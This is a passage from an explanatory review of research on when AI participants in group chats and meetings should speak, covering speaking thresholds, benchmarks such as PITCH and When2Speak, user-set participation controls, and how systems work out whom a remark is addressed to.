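3. A language model writes several new thoughts of under 15 words each. Some are quick reactions, and others use the retrieved material.
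4. The model considers reasons for and against voicing each thought, then rates the motivation to voice it from 1 to 5.
5. The AI voices its best thought if someone has selected it to speak, or if the score reaches the threshold that applies, one for open turns and another for interrupting.

The score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each. If it gives a 60 per cent probability to a rating of 4 and 40 per cent to a 5, the score is 4.4. The system also raises the score by 2 per cent for each step since the AI last spoke, so a thought that starts at 3.5 passes a threshold of 4.09 after eight steps. Liu and colleagues assume that people who have been quiet for a while are more eager to maintain their presence. Even if this is true of people, it is a poor reason to lower the standard for an AI, because the group gains nothing from the AI's presence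 alone.

The AI keeps thoughts it doesn't voice and can use them later. In one simulated chat, an AI held back a remark about a morning run from its invented life story until the others began talking about the weather. This gives the AI some of the benefit of waiting, but it speaks once a thought's score is high enough, without considering whether a better moment is likely to come.

Liu and colleagues first tested the design in conversations among AIs. Ten people compared these conversations with ones from a system that predicted the next speaker and then wrote a line to suit that speaker's persona. They preferred the new design 82 per cent of the time. The two systems differed in what the AIs said as well as when, so timing alone may not explain the preference. Predicting the next speaker was also a weak method, since the language model GPT-4o did no better than chance at it when anyone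 could take the turn.

Twelve people then chatted in pairs with three versions of an AI called Swimmy. Six preferred the middle version, which spoke when a thought scored at least 3.59 and occasionally offered a quick reaction. Four preferred a version that talked almost constantly. Two preferred the most selective version, which had a threshold of 4.09 and no quick reactions, and seven liked it least. People found it too passive or uninterested. These were casual chats about hobbies, travel and weekends, where silence can seem unfriendly. A team trying to finish a budget might well have ranked the versions differently.

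Liu and colleagues set the thresholds by trial and error, and acknowledge that the AI sometimes misses a good opening or interrupts too abruptly. The score also combines how likely people are to want a remark with how much they would gain from it, which Horvitz's rule keeps separate. The balance criterion takes some account of the other speakers, but the threshold stays the same whether two people are listening or twenty. Because the AI picks the thought with the highest of several imprecise scores, it will tend to voice thoughts it has overrated.

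Tanaka and colleagues based their Werewolf agent on this method but replaced its eight criteria with six. Three concern how well a remark fits the conversation and the moment, and the other three cover its usefulness as information, its strategic value and the risk of giving something away. The competition they entered allows four messages per day of the game, and their agent saves the last one to announce its vote. Each earlier message therefore uses up a chance to speak later that day.

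They compared this agent with a simpler one that spoke at random in 30 per cent of open turns. Ten people each watched six games among AI players and gave the scoring agent higher average ratings on all six measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Four people preferred the random agent overall, three preferred the scoring agent, and three rated them equally. The study is too small to show that scoring is useless, but it gives little reason to think that a more elaborate calculation reliably improves a conversation.

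The most frequent complaint about the scoring agent was that players failed to answer direct questions. Tanaka and colleagues attribute this to delay, because the agent called its language model five times for each new message, while the random agent called it only twice. They suggest a shorter process when someone addresses the AI by name. The murder-mystery study *Who speaks next?* supports checking first whether someone has addressed the AI. Its AI players had significantly fewer dialogue breakdowns when the system looked for questions and requests directed at a particular player.

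Developers have since put a simpler form of scoring into ordinary software. In Swarms, a toolkit for running several AI agents together, each agent in a group chat rates from 0 to 1 how much a message calls for its reply. The instructions tell agents to give low scores to filler agreement and repeated points, and not to raise the score just to keep the chat going. Other teams have trained models to choose between speaking and staying silent.

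### Letting the group set the threshold

A developer can't know in advance how much an interruption will disrupt a particular group, but the group's members can say. Houde, Brimijoin and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Controlling AI Agent Participation in Group Conversations* with Koala, an AI agent built at IBM for brainstorming in Slack. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a paper on personal AI agents in group chats, reports that people preferred working with Koala to working without it but felt overwhelmed by its unprompted contributions.

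According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a consultancy's summary of the research, 72.2 per cent of participants in the first of two studies preferred a version of the AI that responded only when called on. The sample was probably small. *Group Brainstorming with an AI Agent* (Muller, Houde and colleagues, 2024) describes six sessions with eighteen colleagues, and if this was the same study, 72.2 per cent means thirteen people. Some participants tried to control Koala, the AI agent, by writing to it in the chat, for example "koala - leave the rest to us".

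For the second study, Houde and colleagues made Koala quieter, gave it a newer language model, and added a settings panel. A group could turn off unprompted contributions, change how valuable a contribution had to be before Koala posted it, and choose whether it posted in the main channel or in a side thread. OwnYourAI reports that no group switched to the version that only responded, and that people rated the usefulness of the controls at 4.46 out of 5. Because Koala had also become quieter and more relevant, the study can't show how much of the improvement came from the controls. People also often leave default settings alone, so keeping the proactive version is weaker evidence of preference than choosing it would have been.

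Still, both kinds of setting make sense under the threshold rule. Raising the required value makes Koala speak less often, and LookOut's users could likewise set its thresholds. Moving the AI's messages to a thread makes them less disruptive. If an unwanted message in a thread bothers each of five people a fifth as much as one in the main channel, the threshold falls from 5/11 to 1/7. The AI can then offer more without bothering people who don't open the thread, but they may miss something important.

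A shared setting can still leave some members unhappy. Ana may want constant suggestions while Dev wants quiet, and whoever can open the settings panel decides for both. Houde and colleagues say designers have to decide who can access the controls, as well as what the agent contributes, when and where.

*I Felt Bad After We Ignored Her* (2026) studied pairs of people in discussion with an AI agent. When the agent sat at the virtual table and the pair had no settings panel to control it, they had to tell it to wait, with phrases such as "Hold up, Lisa". How much they restrained it depended partly on how polite and helpful it seemed, so an AI could get more turns than its remarks deserved by being pleasant. When the agent stayed at the edge until invited, pairs often came up with their own ideas first, and the agent then mostly recombined them.

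### Speaking only when named

The simplest policy is for the AI to speak only when someone calls on it by name. OpenClaw, an AI agent that people can connect to their chat services, has a group setting that stores messages that don't mention the agent as context, without replying to them. In group rooms, OpenClaw also makes silence the default. Whatever the model writes stays private unless it takes the separate step of sending a message. Previously, the model usually had to produce a fixed phrase to stay silent, so leaving it out could result in an unwanted post. Now, if the model leaves out the sending step, the group gets no answer, which is usually less disruptive.

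This policy lets people decide when the AI speaks and makes its timing easy to predict. A person's request is also much better evidence that someone wants a contribution than any score a model gives itself, but it doesn't show whether the other members want one. If Ana asks the AI six questions in a row, Ben, Chloe and Dev have to sit through six answers they may not want.

The main argument for proactive speech is that, as with the public holiday, people can't ask about something they don't know they have missed. *Evaluating the Participation of Proactive Scouting Agents in Real-time Human Team Meetings* (2026) applies the same idea to teams making forecasts. Its agents search the internet during the discussion and can share what they find without being asked. Liu and colleagues add that constantly prompting an AI also interrupts the conversation. An AI that waits for requests also favours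 people who are comfortable making them, so a confident member may get far more help than a shy one.

Most of Koala's first users wanted it to wait for a request, while most of Swimmy's disliked the version that came closest to doing so. Both groups were small, and the activities were very different. For work in a group of any size, speaking only when named is the safer default, because an unwanted remark does more harm as the number of listeners grows, and current scores don't account for that. The AI should make an exception for remarks that would benefit most of the group and would come too late if it waited to be asked.

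## How well do AI systems judge when to speak?

An AI that mostly waits for requests still has to recognise the few moments when it should speak unasked. Researchers have tested this ability by asking people when they would have welcomed a remark, and by comparing an AI's decisions with transcripts that show who spoke next. Models guided only by written instructions tend to speak too soon or too often, while some specially trained models miss most of their chances to speak.

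### Asking the people who were there

*When Should AI Chime In?* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most direct test so far, a benchmark called PITCH. Its 89 participants, many of them from universities, held 35 unscripted typed conversations in groups of two to four. They spent 15 to 25 minutes discussing a research question or planning a trip or event. They then reread the transcript and wrote messages containing facts that could have helped, such as train times or a relevant study.

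This produced 384 candidate messages. For each one, members of the group marked the best turn to insert it after and an acceptable window, or said it should not appear at all. They rejected the message in only 44 of 1,091 judgments. PITCH gives every AI model the same messages, so it tests timing separately from the ability to think of something useful. Wang and colleagues also had a language model remove phrases such as "to answer your question", which would have revealed where the message belonged.

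The participants often disagreed about the best moment. They all named the same ideal turn for only 30 per cent of messages. Their earliest and latest choices were typically two turns apart, but for a tenth of the messages the gap was 19 turns or more. They agreed more about which turns were acceptable. Each person's window of acceptable turns was typically about six turns wide, and for 77 per cent of messages at least one turn fell within everybody's window.

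Some of this disagreement arises because the same message can be useful at more than one point in a conversation. A suggestion about snacks fitted both when food first came up and when the group returned to the topic much later. But when somebody asked directly about a bus fare, people tended to agree on where the answer belonged. Participants could revise their choices after seeing each other's, and they kept their ideal turn in 85 per cent of the judgments they revisited. On average, 68 per cent of the other members found a participant's ideal turn acceptable before this step, and 76 per cent did afterwards.

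Scoring against a single correct turn would make little sense with answers like these, so Wang and colleagues check whether a model's choice matches any participant's ideal turn and whether it falls within any participant's window. Both standards are lenient, because a choice can pass when only one member of the group likes it.

### Deciding live

The test covered 15 models in 28 configurations, since most of them ran both with and without extended reasoning. In the live version, the model reads the conversation one turn at a time and decides after each turn whether to post the message. Its first "yes" is final. In an easier version, it also sees the next five turns before each decision. In the easiest, it reads the whole transcript and picks the turn after which to post.

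| Who decides, and what they can see | Someone's ideal turn | Someone's window | Everyone's window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models, whole transcript | 57.8% | 92.7% | 73.3% |
| Models, next five turns | 22.4% | 52.2% | 27.8% |
| Models, live | 19.0% | 50.5% | 24.2% |
| Lay people, live | 23.7% | 53.7% | 33.2% |
| Random turn | 3.7% | 25.5% | 7.6% |

The last column covers only the messages for which the group's windows overlapped.

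When models could read the whole transcript, they chose turns that suited about as many group members as the participants' own choices did. When they had to decide live, they posted 46.4 per cent of messages before anyone's window had opened and 1.0 per cent after every window had closed. On average, they posted 27 per cent of the way through a conversation, while participants placed the messages about halfway through. Letting the models see five more turns helped little, probably because their early messages came an average of 15 turns before the nearest ideal turn.

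Because the first "yes" is final, even a model that is right at nearly every turn will often post too early. Suppose a model has a 3 per cent chance of a wrong "yes" at each of the 20 turns before the window opens. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that it gets through all 20 without one is 0.97 to the power of 20, or 54 per cent. It would therefore post too early 46 per cent of the time, about as often as the models in PITCH did. Real mistakes probably cluster around turns that touch on the topic, so this isn't an estimate of the models' error rate. An AI in a real chat faces the same problem, since it can't take back a message that people have read.

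Wang and colleagues recruited the lay people in the table online, and all were strangers to the conversations. Like the models, they had to decide live, and they could earn a bonus for acceptable placements. They were too early in 39.7 per cent of cases, less often than the models. Their lead on ideal turns is within the margin of error, which is about five or six percentage points whether the sample was 192 placements or 331 (the paper gives both figures). Their lead on turns that suited everyone is more convincing. The researchers also excluded people who seemed to be choosing the first available turns without reading, which removed some of the earliest human placements but none of the models'.

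Results also varied widely between models. The worst configuration matched an ideal turn 6.2 per cent of the time and the best, Gemini 3.6 Flash with extended reasoning, 32.8 per cent, well above the lay average. Live timing is hard for people and machines alike when they don't know where the conversation is going, and PITCH does not show that people have a talent for it that machines lack.

Thirteen of the models produced reasoning that the researchers could inspect. The researchers used another language model to classify the reasons given for speaking. Of these, 92.8 per cent were only that the message was relevant, 7.0 per cent were that the moment was right, and 0.14 per cent involved weighing whether to wait for a later moment. These figures cover only decisions to speak, so they exclude any reasoning about waiting that led a model to stay silent. The instructions also presented the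 choice only as whether to insert the message now, and stated that the model had information that could help.

Even so, the models must have misjudged whether some messages were relevant at the time, as well as neglecting the possibility of a better moment. Participants started each window at the earliest turn where they found the message relevant, so nearly half of the live messages came before anyone in the group considered them relevant.

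### What hindsight leaves out

The participants made their judgments after the conversation was over. If a group planning a trip started discussing hotels at turn 40, its members knew this when they decided where a message about hotel prices belonged, but a model at turn 15 did not. Wang and colleagues accept that the score measures how well a model anticipates these later preferences, and that it can't show how well the participants would have judged when to speak during the conversation.

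A bigger limitation is that a live message would have changed the conversation. If an AI had posted the hotel prices at turn 15, the group might have settled on a hotel first and been glad it did, or it might have lost track of what it was discussing. The transcript can't show which would have happened. "Too early" in PITCH therefore means earlier than people wanted the message in the conversation as it actually happened, and some of those messages might have done no harm if sent live.

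The participants also judged each message as if it were the AI's only contribution. People who welcome one message of 67 words, the typical length in PITCH, may not welcome four in a chat where a typical turn has ten words. The groups were small and English-speaking, and their members were fairly equal in status. A junior employee in a meeting with three directors might choose a different place for a correction.

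### Scoring silence

Most other tests require a decision at every turn, so the score depends heavily on how often silence is right. Suppose an AI should speak after 10 of the 100 messages in a chat. An AI that never speaks is right 90 times. One that speaks at all 10 right moments but also interrupts 15 times is right 85 times. The silent AI has the higher accuracy, even though it missed every moment when it should have spoken.

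Balanced accuracy avoids this by averaging the share of speaking moments and the share of silent moments that the AI gets right. The silent AI scores 50 per cent and the talkative one about 92. But balanced accuracy can give a high score to an AI that talks too much. In this chat, 15 of the talkative AI's 25 remarks were unwanted, and people would surely notice those before they noticed that it spoke all ten times it should have.

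Reporting the errors separately is clearer. The false interruption rate is how often the AI speaks when it should stay silent, here 15 out of 90 turns. The missed intervention rate is how often it stays silent when it should speak, here zero. Precision, the share of the AI's remarks that were wanted, is 40 per cent.

Studies that report only one kind of error are hard to interpret. For *DiscussLLM*, Patel, Melvin and colleagues (2025) used a language model to write tens of thousands of group discussions, each with a single helpful remark by an AI, and trained models on them to speak or stay silent. Training raised the models' "interruption accuracy" from 81.7 to 96.6 per cent. Another system, in which a small model decides whether to speak and a large one writes the remark only when needed, reached 93.2 per cent and took about a fifth of the time per turn. However, this metric counts only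 turns where the AI should be silent, so an AI that never spoke would score 100 per cent. Training clearly reduced interruptions, but the paper gives no rate of missed interventions, and the models may have learned little more than to keep quiet.

*MP-Bench* (Shih, Kuan and colleagues, 2026) put 12 voice agents into recorded conversations with three synthetic speakers. In one task, a speaker always ends by asking the AI by name to settle a dispute. This creates the opposite problem, since a reply is always right, and nine of the 12 agents replied more than 95 per cent of the time. *MP-Bench* therefore adds a second task, a word game in which the AI should speak in half of the cases and stay silent in the rest. All 12 agents scored between 46 and 53 per cent on it, about the same as chance.

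### What training changes

*Speak or Stay Silent* (Bhagtani, Anand and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from business meetings, scripts of the television comedy *Friends* and companies' earnings calls. After each utterance, a model plays one of the listeners and predicts whether that person spoke next. The benchmark contains over 120,000 such decisions.

Eight models judged when to speak without being trained for the task. The best reached a balanced accuracy of 64 per cent, and the smaller open models scored between 43 and 56 per cent. Most of the models leaned towards speaking, especially in the role of someone who was involved in the exchange but did not speak next. In such cases from *Friends*, Qwen3-8B correctly chose silence only 6 per cent of the time.

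Fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on examples, greatly improved most of the open models. The largest gain in balanced accuracy was on the earnings calls, where a small model, Qwen3-4B, rose from 42.6 to 69.3 per cent. According to the paper's summary, training with reasoning traces, where the model writes a one-sentence reason before each decision, produced gains of up to 23 percentage points. That figure matches the rise of another small model, Mistral 7B, from 49 to 72 per cent on the business meetings. But the gains for Qwen3-4B and Mistral 7B both came from training the models to give only the decision. In the only direct comparison, reasoning traces added about two points, from 66.6 to 68.5 per cent.

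Three people who judged 360 of the *Friends* cases averaged 64 per cent, while the best trained model reached about 73 per cent on that material. The higher score doesn't mean that the model is better at judging when it is appropriate to speak, because the benchmark treats whatever happened next as the right answer, and often several people could properly have spoken. When Ben says "They offered us Thursday" to the group planning a training day, Ana, Chloe and Dev may all reply. If Ana replies first, the benchmark counts silence as the right answer for Chloe and Dev. The human judges got only 28 per cent right in the cases where someone was involved but stayed silent, because they usually thought that the person would speak.

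*When2Speak* (Nama, Mendi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by including an AI in the conversations from the start. Language models wrote 16,000 discussions, based on questions from Yahoo Answers, among two to six people and an AI that usually speaks one to three times. The AI makes about 86 per cent of its remarks without being addressed. Models are given the last eight messages and must decide whether the AI should speak next. The right answer is silence in 87 per cent of test cases.

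The following table applies the error rates that Nama and colleagues report for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, to 1,000 turns with the same proportion of silence. It also includes an AI that never speaks, for comparison.

| Version | Wanted remarks made | Wanted remarks missed | Unwanted remarks | Plain accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never speaks | 0 | 130 | 0 | 87% | 50% |
| Written instructions only | 113 | 17 | 636 | 35% | 57% |
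| Trained to choose "speak" or "silent" | 62 | 68 | 38 | 89% | 72% |
| Trained to write the remark or stay silent | 30 | 100 | 6 | 89% | 61% |
| Trained to choose, then rewarded for good decisions | 106 | 24 | 197 | 78% | 79% |

With instructions alone, the model interrupts at nearly three-quarters of the turns where it should be silent. Training it to choose between speaking and silence removes almost all of these interruptions, but the model then misses half of the turns where it should speak. When it is trained to write the remark as well, it misses 77 per cent. The other models trained to write their remarks miss between 74 and 79 per cent.

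The model in the last row was also trained with reinforcement learning, in which it makes many decisions and receives a reward or penalty for each. False interruptions carried an extra penalty, yet the model spoke far more after this training. Nama and colleagues attribute this partly to the training data, in which half of the turns called for a remark. The model's false interruption rate was 23 per cent, more than twice the 10 per cent that they regard as acceptable for real use.

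Whether that last step is an improvement depends on the number of listeners. Under the values used earlier for the threshold rule, a wanted remark adds 6 and an unwanted one subtracts 1 for each listener. With one listener, the rewarded version scores 439 and the version that was only trained to choose scores 334. With five listeners and the same total benefit from a wanted remark, the rewarded version's 197 interruptions outweigh its useful remarks, and the group would be better off with an AI that never spoke, while the more cautious version that was only trained to choose still does some good.

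### Why the errors point in opposite directions

PITCH found models that speak too early, while When2Speak produced models that hardly speak. Llama 3.1 8B makes both kinds of error in the table above, so the choice of model alone can't explain the difference.

Models stay silent too often largely because silence is so common in their training data. A model trained on conversations where silence is right 87 per cent of the time can do well by staying silent whenever it is unsure. Training the same model on an even split of speaking and silent cases made it speak more often. When Nama and colleagues tried reinforcement learning without balancing the cases, the model stopped speaking altogether. The two smallest models stopped speaking even with ordinary fine-tuning.

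It probably also matters whether a model has to write its remark or only choose whether to speak. A remark can begin in many ways, so when the model has to write it, the probability of speaking is split among many possible first words. Suppose a model gives silence a probability of 40 per cent and each of three first words 20 per cent. The total probability of speaking is 60 per cent, but silence is still the most probable single output. This would explain why the models that had to write their remarks missed so many more openings than those that only had to choose "speak".

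The contrast is partly due to scoring, because When2Speak counts each turn separately, while PITCH counts only the first "yes". The version of Llama that learned to choose interrupts at 4.4 per cent of silent turns. If its mistakes were independent, it would speak too early in 59 per cent of conversations with 20 silent turns, more often than the average model in PITCH. PITCH also gives models a message that nearly always belongs somewhere in the conversation, whereas in When2Speak they have to judge whether there is anything worth saying at all.

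Even without training for this task, a model can speak too much or too little depending on its instructions. Qwen3-8B spoke far too readily in the benchmark by Bhagtani and colleagues, but stayed silent at every turn when Nama and colleagues gave it their own instructions and cases. Still, untrained models usually speak too much, in both real and invented conversations. The facilitators in *Designing Synthetic Discussion Generation Systems* (2025) were language models told to step in only when necessary, and they stepped in at nearly every opportunity.

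Nobody has yet run the same trained models through both PITCH and When2Speak, so the exact contribution of each cause is unknown. The missed openings seem to come mostly from the training data and the form of the answer. The early messages in PITCH seem to result from both a real tendency to speak and a test that penalizes a single lapse.

### Invented conversations and real ones

Language models wrote all the discussions in DiscussLLM and When2Speak, and such discussions are unusually orderly. In *Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors*, Kamoi, Godbole and colleagues (2026) gave three models the beginnings of 300 real meetings and debates and asked them to write the next 30 turns. They then used another language model to count ten kinds of untidy behaviour, including interruptions, misunderstandings, evasive answers and changes of subject.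 Its results agreed reasonably well with human judgments for most of the common kinds.

Real people did all ten, while the simulated people did hardly any of them, particularly when a model wrote all 30 turns at once. The real conversations scored 5.7 on a ten-point scale of how collaborative they were, and the simulated ones scored between 8.6 and 9.9.

When Kamoi and colleagues told the models to include these behaviours about as often as the real speakers had, they usually did so too often. One simulated professor had to correct the same misunderstanding repeatedly. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought its overall scores close to the human ones, but its speakers then repeated phrases like "Exactly" and "That's right" too often.

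This matters for timing because an AI often has to decide whether to step in at untidy moments. A person who gives half an answer may be about to finish it, and a group that has wandered off the subject may come back without help. DiscussLLM and When2Speak both asked for the whole discussion in one go, with a natural or clear trigger before the AI speaks. Generating whole discussions at once also gave Kamoi and colleagues their smoothest conversations. When2Speak requested debates and interruptions in some of its discussions, but Kamoi and colleagues' results give little reason to trust that such requests work. Recognising a planted trigger is easier than judging when to speak in a real meeting.

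Wang and colleagues point out that real transcripts show what people said, but not when they would have welcomed a comment that nobody made. PITCH asked the participants, but this took 90 minutes of each person's time and yielded 384 messages, whereas When2Speak has over 216,000 examples. Developers could reasonably train on invented conversations, then test on real ones using judgments from the people involved.

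### Giving the AI a role

How often an AI participant should speak depends on its role, and a facilitator should speak at many moments when a note-taker should not. In *Adaptive Turn-Taking for Real-time Multi-Party Voice Agents*, Mitra, Pandey and colleagues (2026) therefore give their system, ModeratorLM, a written description of its role. The system receives speech in pieces of half a second to three seconds, along with a transcript that names each speaker. After each piece, it either takes the turn and replies or stays silent. A second version can write out its reasoning before deciding.

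In one example, Nisha suggests talking about influence and leadership, and Lance agrees. When the system plays a crisp, authoritative news anchor, it reasons that this is an opening to give the discussion some structure. When it plays a composed, non-intrusive anchor, it holds back, reasoning that the others need time to build momentum.

Mitra and colleagues trained the system on real conversations and then on about 75,000 invented ones with 125 different roles. For a test on recordings of real meetings, they treated one of the speakers as the assistant and checked whether the system spoke when that person had.

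| System | Precision | Share of the person's turns it took |
|---|---|---|
| Same training without roles | 58% | 33% |
| ModeratorLM | 77% | 51% |
| ModeratorLM with reasoning | 81% | 74% |

ModeratorLM spoke at only 1 per cent of the moments when it should have been silent, with or without reasoning. It did about as well on the real meetings as on invented conversations. This is some evidence that training on invented conversations can carry over to real ones, at least if the system has also learned from real conversations.

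Some of the gain may come from the test itself. The researchers generated a role description for the person they had chosen in each meeting, and if it reflected how talkative that person was, the system had information that a role written for a new meeting would not provide. The reasoning version also started from a different base model, so its lead may not be entirely due to reasoning. And the test always cut the recording at a change of speaker, which a live system can't do in advance. In a variation with invented talk cut into fixed two-second pieces, the basic version did much better, apparently because the last piece before the assistant's turn tended to be shorter, which revealed that the assistant was next.

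ModeratorLM also depends heavily on its transcript. Without one, the basic version took only 14 per cent of its turns in the invented conversations, down from 57. An automatic transcript with about one wrong word in 15 did almost no harm, but the system that produced it received separate audio from each speaker's microphone. In many meetings, a single microphone picks up everyone in the room. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Abilities for Addressee, Turn-change, and Next Speaker Prediction*, Fukuda, Kano and colleagues (2026) found that a model with access to sound and video predicted changes of speaker in meetings better than text-only models did, but not as well as people.

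In a word game devised by Shih and colleagues, a text model that read a perfect transcript without speaker labels made the right choice 49 per cent of the time, no better than the voice agents. With a label on each turn, it was right 98 per cent of the time. A voice agent that can't tell speakers apart has little chance of working out whose turn it is. But the game has simple rules and no awkward silences, so the result doesn't show that labels would solve the problem of timing in a real meeting.

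## How can an AI tell whom a remark is for, and whom should it address?

A transcript that names each speaker doesn't show whom they are talking to. If Ana asks "Can you check that?" in a meeting with three other people and an AI, the AI has to work out whether "you" refers to the AI before deciding whether to answer. If it answers, it has to make clear whom the answer is for.

### How people show whom they mean

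A name usually makes clear whom a remark is for, but Rühlemann notes in *Gaze alternation predicts inclusive next-speaker selection* (2024) that names are rare in conversation and often serve other purposes. Speakers mostly show whom they are addressing by looking at that person, which works only if the person sees the look. Peter Auer explains in *Gaze, addressee selection and turn-taking in three-party interaction* (2017) that the word "you" helps because it makes listeners check whom the speaker is looking at. A transcript records the "you" but not the look that tells people in the room who is meant. Rühlemann cites a later study by Auer in which the person the speaker looked at last during a question answered it 74 per cent of the time.

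Lerner (2003), in *Selecting next speaker*, added tacit forms of addressing, which depend on the circumstances and the content of the remark. A speaker can select one person without naming or looking at them by asking a question only that person could answer. In one of Rühlemann's recordings, two of three people had been to a pub together, and one of them asked about a girl they had met there, so the question could only be for the other. Such cases were uncommon in these recordings. More often, speakers selected someone by asking a follow-up question about what that person had just said.

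Speakers also look at people without choosing them to speak next. Auer studied two hour-long conversations, each among three German students, some of whom wore eye-tracking glasses. A speaker telling both listeners something looked back and forth between them, and the one being looked at near the end had the best claim to speak next. Rühlemann found that this alternation also marks questions that anyone may answer. A person who glances at the AI's screen may therefore just be including it in the audience.

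Listeners' gaze can also show whom a question is for. Holler and Kendrick (2015), in *Unaddressed participants' gaze in multi-person interaction*, tracked the eyes of the third person in seven three-way conversations while one participant asked another a question. Before the question had ended, the third person often looked towards the person who would answer. An AI with sound but no camera can't see whom the speaker is looking at or whom the other listeners expect to answer.

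### One question, three possible addressees

Suppose Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev are still planning their training day. Ben says, "The library holds forty people, I think," and Ana asks, "Can you check that?" Ben could phone the library, Chloe has its brochure open on a laptop, and the AI can search the web. Dev is out of the room. Several cues could show whom Ana is asking.

| Cue | Whom it suggests | What the AI needs to notice it |
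|---|---|---|
| Ana adds a name | The person or AI she names | Text |
| Ana looks at someone as she says "you" | Whoever she is looking at | A camera |
| Ben has just made the claim | Ben | Text with speaker labels |
| The figure appears only in the brochure | Chloe | Knowledge of who has what |
| Ana asked the AI to look up the last two facts | The AI | The earlier transcript |
| Ana speaks more loudly and slowly than before | The AI, because some people talk to machines this way | Sound |
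| Ben says "Sure", or Chloe starts scrolling | Ben or Chloe | Sound or a camera, and a short wait |

Apart from a name, most of these cues only make one addressee more likely, so the AI has to combine them. Suppose the transcript suggests a 60 per cent chance that Ana means Ben, 10 per cent that she means Chloe and 30 per cent that she means the AI. The AI's camera then shows Ana looking at the AI's screen. In *BEARING*, Lobandi, Chileshe and colleagues (2026) analysed meeting recordings and found that speakers looked at their addressee during only 45 per cent of remarks meant for one person. Assume speakers look at each of the other participants 15 per cent of the time.

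Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of that look gives 0.6 × 0.15 = 0.09 for Ben, 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.015 for Chloe and 0.3 × 0.45 = 0.135 for the AI. The AI's share of the total is 56 per cent, so Ana's look has nearly doubled the probability that she means the AI, but she could well mean Ben. The AI could wait a moment to see whether he responds, or ask, "Shall I check?" If Ana had looked at Ben instead, the AI's share would have fallen to 14 per cent, and it should have stayed silent.

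### How often machines get it wrong

Language models used to miss most remarks meant for one person. In *An LLM Benchmark for Addressee Recognition in Multi-modal Multi-party Dialogue*, Inoue, Lala and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o transcripts of Japanese discussions among three people and asked whom, if anyone, each turn invited to speak next. The model was right 80.9 per cent of the time. It would have scored 80.6 per cent by always answering "nobody in particular", because only 75 of the 387 turns were directed at a particular person. GPT-4o identified the right person in nine of those 75.

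One question it missed was about the city of Nagoya and was meant for a participant who was about to recommend Nagoya, so the model would have needed the kind of background knowledge that tacit addressing relies on. When Inoue and colleagues added gaze directions that software had estimated from video, the model found 12 of the 75, but it also named someone in 33 turns that were open to anyone, up from eight.

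Newer models do much better on clear cases. *On the Structure of Address in Multi-Party Dialogue* (Mori, Inoue and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent systems that use sound and video score above 0.9, where 1 is perfect, when a single next speaker is identifiable. But many cases aren't clear even to people. When three annotators judged 3,078 turns from similar discussions, their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. They often disagreed about whether a turn was for one person or for everyone. A speaker may well be talking mainly to Ben and partly to the room, and Mori and colleagues found that a sliding scale of how much a turn addressed each listener predicted the listeners' behaviour better than a yes-or-no label did.

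Lobandi and colleagues found the same difficulty in 9,498 utterances from meetings and from conversations recorded with smart glasses. None of their methods identified the addressee with much more than 60 per cent accuracy. Marking where a voice came from raised accuracy in identifying the speaker from 54 to 74 per cent, but raised addressee accuracy by only about two points. In the meetings, when a remark was known to be for one person, a simple rule picked the right person 79 per cent of the time. Telling whether a remark was for one person or the group was much harder, with a balanced accuracy of 56 to 63 per cent, where guessing gives 50. An AI participant needs to make this distinction because it may answer a question put to the group, but should let the person addressed answer a question meant only for them.

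Models may also rely too heavily on gaze. *Who Is Talking to the Agent?* (Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki, 2026) uses 40 scripted conversations between two invented people and an AI in a virtual room. Some questions, such as "What time does that place close?", could have been meant for either listener. When the speaker faced the intended listener, telling the model Qwen3.6 where the speaker was facing raised its accuracy at identifying that listener from 56 to 99.5 per cent. When the speaker faced the other listener, the same information lowered its accuracy from 55 to 9 per cent.

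Those low scores are partly a result of the design. The wording was deliberately ambiguous, so a person would probably have followed the speaker's gaze too, and the "intended" listener existed only in the researchers' plan. But in real meetings people often look elsewhere while they talk, so an AI that treats gaze as decisive will make many mistakes. Another of the models made a more basic mistake, replying to 62 per cent of remarks that were clearly for the other person, including some that used that person's name.

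Confusion about who is speaking to whom can do more harm when the AI can act on requests. *Voice Agents* (2026) points out that a system that answers questions may only give an irrelevant answer, while an agent may carry out a request on behalf of the wrong person. An AI that books rooms should therefore be surer that someone is talking to it than one that only looks up opening times.

### A robot with two people

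*Multi-party open-ended conversation with a social robot* (Abbo, Pinto-Bernal and colleagues, 2026) tested a complete system on Furhat, a robot head with a projected face. Thirty young adults talked to it in pairs. In the parallel setting, each person had a separate conversation with the robot, taking turns every few exchanges. In the group setting, all three talked together. The robot combined a camera, a set of microphones and voice recognition to work out who was speaking, and GPT-3.5 wrote its replies and chose whom to address.

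The robot directed 92.6 per cent of its replies to the right person in the parallel setting and 79.3 per cent in the group. These figures measure whom the robot answered, not how well it recognised whether a remark was for it or for the other person, which is the harder problem in a meeting. The choice was also easy in the parallel setting, since the robot usually answered whoever had spoken last and the two people rarely spoke to each other.

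The robot made mistakes when people in the group talked over each other. When one participant mentioned cycling and the other cut in to ask about mountain biking, the robot responded about mountain biking but addressed the person who had mentioned cycling. Voice recognition identified the speaker of only 18 per cent of group utterances, so the robot relied heavily on faces. At times it looked at one person while replying to the other. The results could be quite different with more people, older participants or a newer model.

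### When any speech may trigger a reply

People adapt to an AI that can't tell whom they are talking to. *Everything Counts* (Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář, 2025) draws on 100 recordings of museum visitors with a robot called Pepper and 11 of people using ChatGPT's voice mode at home. Both systems treated nearly any speech they detected as something to answer. People spoke up when they wanted a reply, and whispered, turned away or gestured when they didn't.

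In one recording, three men are playing cards while ChatGPT explains the game to one of them, Cédric. He asks it how many cards each player gets. Guillaume, who is dealing, holds up three fingers and mouths "trois", but ChatGPT says ten. The others show their doubts with looks and a whisper. Cédric tells ChatGPT that they would rather play with three, and it replies that this is perfect.

Emma, who has lost her central vision, had never used a voice agent and wanted ChatGPT to read a newspaper aloud. Whenever she encouraged it with a word like "yes" or "okay", it was liable to stop, sometimes mid-word. After the fifth interruption she grimaced and clicked her tongue, and she did not encourage it again in the remaining minutes.

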